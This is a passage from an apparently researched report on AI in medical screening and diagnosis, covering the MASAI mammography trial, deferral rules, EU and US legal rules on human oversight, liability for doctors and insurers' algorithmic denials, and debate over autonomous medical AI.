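| 10, highest 1% of all scores | Two | AI marks, and an instruction to recall unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |

About 7% of the mammograms scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only at the end of their own reading. The AI therefore determined how much human attention each mammogram received, but radiologists decided which women to recall.

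| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%) and needed 44% fewer readings. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference, which *Augmentation or erosion?* notes was not statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have got better at working with the AI as the trial went on.

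Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that this rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI passed the test, but the trial did not show that it prevents such cancers.

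These rates amount to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed in that time without AI. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that doctors could now treat early, and others may have been harmless.

This also affects how to read the trial's sensitivity figures, 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, because finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. If the AI mostly found dangerous cancers early, the women screened with it should have fewer advanced cancers in later screening rounds. In Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls for studies of those rounds.

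The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from dividing the work, because radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues showed them the scores to make them slower to recall low-risk women and quicker to recall high-risk ones. The radiologists still used their own judgment, and recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest 1% of scores. Recalling all of them would have caused many more false alarms.

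Programmes in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers with AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the Danish programme cut its reading workload by a third. But these studies were not randomised. MASAI itself used one AI product in a country that recalls few women, and nearly all of its radiologists had more than five years' experience.

### Images that no radiologist reads

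In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram. A programme could save more time by letting software clear the normal ones without a radiologist. Radiologists in German breast screening interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

Some tuberculosis programmes already allow software to screen people out without a radiologist looking at their X-rays. The software scores each chest X-ray, and only people who score above a threshold have their sputum tested. In the data from Bangladesh that Dvijotham and colleagues used, the most sensitive of the five AI systems missed 7% of the people with tuberculosis, while radiologists missed 11%. It also sent fewer people without tuberculosis for the test. But this software looks only for tuberculosis,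 while a radiologist might notice another disease on the same X-ray.

For breast screening, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a second Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval of 93% to 104%. Even with similar totals, the AI and the radiologists can miss different cancers. If the AI wrongly clears an image with high confidence, nobody looks at it, whereas a second radiologist might have caught the cancer.

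Such errors are also hard to find later. Suppose a programme uses AI to clear 70,000 mammograms a year like the first one in the example. The AI misses 70 cancers and radiologists would have missed 35, so using it results in 35 extra missed cancers but saves 70,000 readings and 350 needless recalls. If a radiologist rereads a random 1% of the cleared images, those 700 images will include, on average, about a third of one extra missed cancer. In most years the check would find none. The programme could instead look up which of the cleared women later developed cancer, but that could take two years.

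The rule in the example would clear these images because it gives 200 readings the same weight as one missed cancer. Anyone who finds that unacceptable should object to the weights, since a more accurate estimate of the risk would not remove the trade-off.

### Why human error is hard to predict

A deferral rule has to estimate how likely a radiologist is to be wrong about an image the radiologist has not yet read. One radiologist rarely reads enough similar cases for a personal estimate. CoDoC uses the average for all readers, which may be good enough. In the British data, CoDoC improved the results of every reader tested, including readers whose opinions were not used to train it.

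The same person's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper presents a rule that uses the time and the human's recent results to send fewer cases to the human when they are likely to be tired. In a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, the rule raised the average AUC from about 0.79 to 0.84, but the simulation exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

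Such a rule gets data on the human's accuracy only from the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, there will be no data to show that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending a few cases to keep collecting this data. They also warn that when the rule rates the human as unreliable, the AI takes over more cases, so fewer people can notice if the AI is failing.

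Deferral may change how well people read images. A radiologist who receives only difficult images sees cancer more often and normal tissue less often. Expecting cancer could help the radiologist find more of it but also cause more false alarms. Losing practice with normal images could make harmless variations look suspicious. MASAI did not test this, because its radiologists continued to read the normal mammograms. Difficult images also take longer to read, so a 44% reduction in readings may save less than 44% of the hours.

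The patients and equipment can change as well. Dvijotham and colleagues' mammography AI, trained on British and American images, was less accurate when they tested it on women from another American screening centre. After they retrained CoDoC on several thousand local cases, it matched the radiologists' cancer detection and cut recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000 women. They could retrain it because radiologists had read all of those cases. A hospital that lets AI clear normal images no longer collects radiologists' opinions on them, so it would have to keep sending some to a radiologist to check whether the division still makes sense.

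## Who answers for a decision made on a machine's prediction?

If software clears a mammogram by itself and misses a cancer, no radiologist made the mistake. Many laws on AI try to prevent this situation by requiring a person to oversee the system or make the final decision. An injured patient then has somebody to hold responsible, but blaming the overseer or decision-maker is fair only if they had a realistic chance of getting the decision right.

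### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes automatic reliance on correct output.

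Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, since wrong advice lowered the scores of even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but sets no test of whether overseers catch errors. Its most specific rule, which covers only software that identifies people at a distance, requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for police and border control.

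The European Commission's *Article 26* requires users of an AI system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In practice, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that if the system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the supplier's instructions will matter.

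These duties do not apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, announcing the 2026 amendment, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amendment also lets the EU limit the Act's application where product law already contains similar requirements for AI. Some of the rules for overseeing a hospital's diagnostic software may therefore come from medical device law instead.

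### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company might hope to avoid this rule by selling a score to another company, which then makes the formal decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling.

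SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After it supplied negative information about a woman identified in the court judgment as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights because it considered them trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

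The CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The lender would then have had a duty to explain the score, generally without the information to do so, and SCHUFA, which produced the score and could have explained it, would have had no such duty.

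A score that counts as an automated decision is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. The person can then give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data, which require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

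The SCHUFA ruling depends on how lenders behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, so the same score might not count as a decision if lenders often departed from it. The Court did not say what percentage of the time lenders must follow the score. In medicine such a percentage could mislead, since even a careful radiologist agrees with an accurate tool nearly every time. To find out whether the tool's output is in effect the decision, a court would need evidence of what the radiologist does when the tool is wrong. A hospital whose staff turned away almost every low-scoring referral without reading the letter would be much closer to the SCHUFA case.

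Article 22 may still change. The European Commission has proposed loosening it, and EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the proposal would no longer treat automated decisions as prohibited except in limited cases. The member states' first draft rejected that change, according to the German news report *Datenschutz-Reform* (February 2026). The member states agreed on their position in October, but negotiations must wait until the European Parliament settles its own, which should happen in February 2027, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

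### Do oversight rules protect people or systems?

The most developed attack on these rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials could overrule it, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which experiments show they do badly.

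He also argues that the rules do harm, because a promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. Suppose a benefits agency knows that a program will wrongly reject 1,000 people a year, but adopts it because caseworkers will review every rejection. If the caseworkers catch 200 errors, 800 people are still wrongly denied benefits. The agency can then blame the caseworkers, and the supplier can point out that its product only gave advice.

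Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, with experiments where necessary. The public could then review the case and reject it. An agency without such evidence could not use human oversight to justify the system. The proposal is for governments, and its public review would be hard to apply to a private hospital. But a hospital could easily meet the demand for evidence by counting how often its doctors rightly and wrongly overrule a tool during a trial period.

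In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, when oversight fails, blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Official accounts stressed the operators' errors, although an indicator light had led them to believe that an open valve was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

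The same pattern appeared again in 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that rarely needed help. Case studies like these illustrate how blame can shift, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

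Defenders of oversight reply that a human may serve purposes other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, slowing the process down, and taking responsibility. Someone who loses custody of a child may reasonably want to face a person who can explain why, even if that person is no better than the software at predicting harm. But they also criticise lawmakers for requiring a human without specifying the purpose, because explaining a decision requires different skills and powers from correcting it.

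Another reply is that institutions have always had to manage fallible people. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of the evidence against overseers and proposes treating them with the same suspicion that democracies direct at officials. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide in groups where possible, and answer to a body that can review what they did.

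People sometimes catch a machine's errors, as the child protection screeners in Allegheny County did when the software displayed the wrong scores. Someone who is poor at spotting single mistakes may also notice when a system fails completely, and it is then valuable that they can stop it. This is consistent with Green's main demand, because he wants agencies to test oversight, not abolish it. The disagreement is about whether agencies must have evidence that oversight works before they use a system. Requiring it may make people wait longer for a useful system, but gathering it later leaves people unprotected if the oversight turns out not to work.

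### Sued for following, sued for refusing

A patient who sues an American doctor for malpractice must generally show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have given in the same situation, and that this caused an injury. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen apply this test to AI advice. A doctor who gives standard care is usually not liable, even if the AI correctly recommended something else. A doctor who departs from standard care because the AI recommended it can be liable if the patient is harmed. The legally safest course is therefore to use AI only to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway, which loses the benefit of AI when its advice is better than standard care.

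This could change as AI spreads, because the standard of care depends on what competent doctors do. In *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, Aiersilan (2026) argues that doctors may be liable both for following wrong advice and for failing to use an accurate tool that was available. This is an argument about where the law may go, and few court decisions exist to test it. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha (2024) report that their search for precedents found only 51 relevant cases of physical injury involving software of any kind.

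Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) therefore asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, participants read about a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving AI advice, and whose patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor. Jurors may be more tolerant of doctors who follow AI than Price and colleagues feared.

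In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite situation by having 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| Missed finding | No AI used | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
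| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

Participants blamed the radiologist much more for missing a problem when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed it too, they blamed the radiologist about as much as when there was no AI, and the differences could be due to chance. This fits Elish's argument, because the AI's error did little to reduce the blame on the radiologist. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient.

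The result gives radiologists a reason to follow alerts they believe are false. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans and is right about 20 of them. A skilled radiologist dismisses 60 of the 80 false alarms, but also one of the 20 correct flags. Sparing 60 patients needless tests may be worth one missed finding, depending on how serious it is. But those 60 patients will probably never know they avoided the tests, while the one whose disease the radiologist missed can show a jury the alert.

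Real juries might behave differently because they hear expert witnesses, see evidence from both sides and discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The experiments are better evidence of what worries doctors and their insurers than of how many cases doctors would lose.

In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recalls a question from Mello, a leading health law scholar at Stanford. If a doctor has learned to trust an AI system because it was right the last 20 times, is it fair that the doctor is the one who gets sued when it goes badly wrong? Twenty correct answers are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that is wrong 5% of the time still has more than a one-in-three chance of being right 20 times in a row. But the law expects a doctor to catch the system's next error,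 even though any one doctor sees few of its errors.

Aiersilan proposes treating the doctor and the AI as a single responsible unit, with hospital rules that protect clinicians who overrule a flawed recommendation. The protection is useful, but software cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so courts would still have to divide the damages among the doctor, the hospital and the developer. The hospital has more control over the error rate than the doctor does, because it chooses the tool, sees its results across thousands of patients and decides how many cases each doctor reviews. The developer also has control over the error rate. A revised EU product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim against its maker without proving negligence.

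### Insurers' algorithms and the doctor who signs

American health insurers often require doctors to get their approval before giving a treatment, a process called prior authorization. Insurers refuse if they decide the treatment is not medically necessary. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* cites a survey in which about three in four insurance plans used AI to help approve requests, and about 8% to 12% used it to support denials.

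State laws focus on denials. California's SB 1120 has been in force since January 2025, according to OPEN MINDS's *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the relevant field may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

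The American Medical Association describes a stricter ban in Texas, and The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) covers four laws from 2026.

| State | In force from | Rule for denials based on medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the denial "wholly or partly" |
| Washington | June 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may deny, and not by relying solely on AI |
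| Iowa | July 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis, and a qualified reviewer must decide |
| Georgia | January 2027 | A clinician must take part in the review, and AI may not supersede their judgement |
| Utah | January 2027 | The reviewer must exercise independent medical judgement |

An insurer can satisfy a ban on AI as the "sole basis" for a denial by adding a reviewer who contributes very little. A law that requires "independent medical judgement" demands more, but an outsider cannot see whether the reviewer exercised it. Washington also requires insurers to report what percentage of their denials AI aided, which at least helps regulators decide which insurers to examine.

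By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions, according to KFF figures reported by Digital Health Insights. The count excludes Arizona, although the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists it among the states that restricted AI in 2025. Arizona is left out because its final law is not specifically about AI. According to the American Medical Association, earlier versions of the bill were, but the final law requires a medical director to review each denial independently, whatever the source of the recommendation.

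State laws also leave many people out, because a federal law usually shields private employers' self-insured plans from state insurance rules (Becker's Payer Issues, *Federal vs. state AI rules*). Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The White House wants federal policy to override many state AI laws, and in late 2025 it ordered the Justice Department to challenge those it considers too burdensome. By mid-2026, the department had done little beyond a lawsuit over a Colorado law (Manatt Health, *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care*, 2026).

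Two disputes lie behind many of these laws. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to compare claims with a list of approved tests for each diagnosis. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had signed off more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software rather than AI, and that it reviewed claims only after patients had received care. If the reported figures are right, the doctors could not have read the patients' records, and it makes no difference to the patients whether the software counts as AI.

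The other dispute concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for nursing care, and that the tool has an error rate of 90%. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. The 90% figure comes from the share of appeals that patients won, but the lawsuit itself says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. We can infer almost nothing about the accuracy of 1,000 denials from about two appeals.

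In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true. A Senate subcommittee had found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company automated more of the process. These figures do not establish that an algorithm caused the rise.

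A 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT reported that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, they were formally allowed to depart from the prediction but could lose their jobs for doing it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) reports that patients at five large insurers won about half of their appeals in 2025. High success rates on appeal are often cited as evidence against the algorithms. This rate suggests that many first decisions were poor, but people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not, and the figures do not separate denials that involved AI from those that did not.

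Medicare, the federal programme for older Americans, began a trial of AI in prior authorization in January 2026. Only clinicians can deny a request, but the companies that run the reviews earn a share of the money they save. That gives the companies a reason to prefer clinicians who agree with a recommendation to deny. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes complaints from doctors and patients about errors and delays, but these don't show whether the clinicians are really deciding.

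### What a real power to decide requires

To be more than a signature, the human decider needs four things: time, information, authority to refuse, and protection from any penalty for refusing.

Time is the easiest to check. A reviewer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to confirm a billing code but not to read a patient's history. California limits how long an insurer may take to make a decision but does not set a minimum time for the reviewer to spend on it. Regulators could ask for the distribution of review times, since an average can hide thousands of cases that nobody opened.

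The person deciding also needs information that did not come from the machine, such as the original scan, the treating doctor's letter or a conversation with the patient. A summary written by the same software is not enough, because it may leave out the fact that the software missed. They also need to know how often the system is wrong in similar cases, and to find out later what happened to the patients.

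Authority to refuse means that the decider's answer takes effect. If overruling the software requires a supervisor's approval but accepting its prediction takes one click, the decider is not equally free to do either. Requiring written reasons for refusing but not for agreeing has a similar effect.

Someone who rejects a machine's prediction may miss a target, get a poor performance review or be sued. Employers can remove the first two penalties by judging staff on whether they were right to reject predictions rather than on how often they did so. Only courts and legislators can remove the threat of a lawsuit, for example by protecting a doctor who examined the patient, recorded a sound reason for rejecting an alert and turned out to be wrong.

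Even with all four, a person may still overlook the machine's errors. The employer can measure how often this happens by occasionally inserting cases with known mistakes, as airports test screeners by projecting images of fake weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers approve most of the planted errors, the employer knows the oversight does not work and has little excuse for blaming a reviewer who misses a real one.

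## Should the machine decide alone where it does better?

Laws that require a human decider assume that care is safer with a doctor in charge. In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay that disputes this for much of medicine. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla, 2026) argues from three premises:

1. Generative AI already matches or outperforms licensed doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
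2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose their skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together.

Emanuel and his co-authors conclude that AI alone will probably provide the best care in these tasks, and that having doctors correct its errors will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" areas of cognitive medical work by 2030. Doctors would still do surgery, deliver babies and perform other physical procedures that robots cannot.

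Three of the four authors have financial ties to the industry. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online clinic whose chief executive is his son Neal Khosla, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Curai uses doctors for prescriptions and complicated cases, so it could save money if regulators stopped requiring them. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in health care companies, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*.

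These interests do not make the argument wrong. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Emanuel told Khosla for years that doctors' work was too complex for AI, and changed his mind only recently. But the authors selected and summarised the evidence themselves, so the main studies are worth examining one by one.

### How a doctor can make a better machine worse

Emanuel explains the third premise in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026): the better the AI, the more likely a doctor who overrules it is making a mistake. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A doctor catches half of its 100 errors but also wrongly overrules one in 50 of its right answers, so the doctor gains 50 correct decisions and loses 18. If a later version is right in 990 cases and the doctor overrules it at the same rates, the doctor gains 5 correct decisions and loses about 20.

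This agrees with the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger member. The essay also cites a review of 52 clinical studies, which gives weaker support because it found only that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone, not that they did worse. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes an analysis of 52 studies in which fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the doctor and the AI working alone. Because some teams did succeed, the third premise describes a tendency, and a hospital would have to check whether it holds for its own doctors and software.

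Emanuel and his co-authors also compare medicine with chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and for some years afterwards a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone. By 2017, computers alone had surpassed the best mixed teams. However, a chess program has the position of every piece, and everyone agrees on who won. A doctor in the room may see things that are missing from a medical system's data, which is limited to what somebody has recorded and the answers to questions the system has asked.

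### Accuracy when someone supplies the facts

In April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues published a study in *Science* that tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, on the records of real emergency patients. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, they gave the model the notes a nurse makes when a patient arrives at a Boston emergency department. It named the exact diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors.

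The model's lead over the better doctor was about nine patients, and two doctors are too few to represent the profession. But the study included five other experiments, some on treatment decisions, and compared the model with many more doctors. Bias among the judges probably doesn't explain the lead, because doctors who tried to guess which lists of diagnoses came from the AI were right only 15% and 3% of the time.

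Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, had to ask for information instead of receiving it all at the start. The *JAMA* essay cites an early test on 56 difficult cases with a budget of $8,000 per case. MAI-DxO was right about four times as often as the doctors, at 19.1% lower cost, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a fairer comparison, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Generalist doctors and the AI again worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, but the doctors now had reference materials. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right a little more than twice as often as the doctors.

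The table also includes two other tests of diagnosis. Medical Economics reports the results for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and Hindustan Times reports those for MIRA, a system that works with simulated patient records.

| Test | AI alone | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, notes on arrival at an emergency department | 67% | 55% and 50% |
| MAI-DxO, very hard published cases | 83% | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |
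| o3, complex cases | 60% | 16% |
| MIRA, simulated records | 88% | 78% |

The rows are not comparable with one another. In the o3 test, for instance, the AI diagnosed 377 cases and the 20 doctors diagnosed only 302 of them. The very hard cases also exaggerate the difference patients would notice, because a generalist would normally send such a patient to a specialist. The results for more typical emergency cases are therefore more relevant to ordinary care, and the AI's lead there is still large.

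Few critics now dispute this part of the argument. The physician Vinay Prasad writes that AI could make some medical decisions better than most doctors, and is surprised that anyone would disagree. Robert Wachter, who leads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, replied to the essay with *On Straw Men and Doormen*. He agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors who intervene will sometimes get in the way.

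He objects to the word "curated". A trained person has usually prepared the case before the AI sees it. The nurse in Boston had already decided which of the patient's remarks to write down, and a doctor who writes up a published case already knows the diagnosis. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a paper in *Nature Medicine*, reviews such comparisons and finds that most rely on simulated or neatly structured cases, so they do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care. MAI-DxO's tests partly address the objection, because the system had to choose its next question, which is part of finding the facts. But a simulation gave the replies, without the errors real patients make when they forget their medicines or misunderstand a question.

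John Whyte of the AMA adds that many of the studies were not blinded and that some do not support the essay's claim. The essay mentions a few studies in which doctors did at least as well as AI, including some on unusual cases and on a heart rhythm disorder that comes and goes. According to TecnoAndroid, Emanuel replied that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the essay is a forecast about the next four years.

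### Getting the facts from a patient

The main evidence that AI can collect the facts itself is an earlier study of AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis. Actors played patients in 159 consultations, and AMIE and primary care doctors each interviewed them by text chat. Specialists rated how well each interview covered the patient's history. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler that gives the share of favourable ratings.

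| Part of the interview | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Current complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Symptoms elsewhere in the body | 88% | 35% |
| Past illnesses | 85% | 50% |
| Medicines | 68% | 45% |
| Family history | 50% | 21% |

Text chat suits a language model better than a doctor, who normally takes a history by talking and can type only a few questions in the time available. Thoroughness also raises the ratings, though it is not always what a patient needs. Still, the results show that AMIE can extract information, at least from people who answer its questions. This contradicts a common claim about chatbots, which the physician Lee Schwamm makes in The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* when he says that a chatbot "has no way to extract that information itself". Schwamm is more convincing about the subtle signs that doctors learn to read and almost never write down,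 because a text chat cannot show that a patient looks grey or winces when sitting down.

On the other side, Wachter cites a study from the University of Oxford. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek help. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to language models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Wachter's explanation for the gap is that patients often do not know which details matter, so a doctor has to ask.

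Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were relaying someone else's case, not describing their own symptoms, and could garble it. For example, one scenario described the worst headache of the person's life, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, but the participant told the chatbot about a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that someone who really had that headache would have told the chatbot it was the worst of their life.

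The weakness raised in the reply is real, but it also affects the AMIE study, whose actors were describing illnesses they did not have. Unlike the Oxford participants, those actors were trained to play patients, so the AMIE study may show how an interview goes when the patient is unusually clear. People who are really ill are not always good at describing their illness, either. Someone with a terrible headache will mention the pain, but may not think to mention a new medicine or a fall the week before.

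The studies also differed in who led the conversation, which may matter more. The Oxford participants had to decide what to tell a general-purpose chatbot, while AMIE's developers had designed it to lead the interview. If this explains the results, the Oxford study is a reason for caution about the chatbots that people use at home, but less so about a system built to question its users.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite Zeltzer and colleagues' study of a virtual clinic as evidence from real patients that AI does better than doctors who have its help, but those doctors may not have looked at its advice. The study does show that software can question people with simple complaints well enough to give good advice in most cases.

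### What the patient wants

Even when a diagnosis is correct, the choice of treatment can depend on what the patient prefers. In NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, a doctor who studies treatment decisions describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One may prefer surgery or radiation now, despite the risk of incontinence and sexual problems, while the other may prefer to have the tumour monitored.

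The *JAMA* essay says that AI is good at prescribing treatment that follows guidelines. That does not settle this case, because either option could follow the guidelines for both men. A study that scores treatment by whether it follows guidelines will find no difference between a doctor who asks what the patient cares about and a machine that does not.

A system that can interview a patient about chest pain can also ask how he would feel about incontinence, and it has more time than most doctors to wait for an answer. We don't yet know whether patients would get treatments that fit their values as often as they do now, and none of the comparisons in the essay measured that.

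Wachter's larger objection is that doctors do work that nobody notices until it is gone. He calls overlooking such work the doorman fallacy. Expensive buildings with automatic doors still employ doormen because they also accept parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Doctors similarly do more than diagnose and prescribe. For instance, they tell patients that they are dying and help them choose what to do next.

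Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone. They write that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that between 15% and 35% of older people living at home receive drugs that specialists advise against for their age. They prefer a comparison with driverless cars, and cite a figure that cars with human drivers and automatic safety features kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

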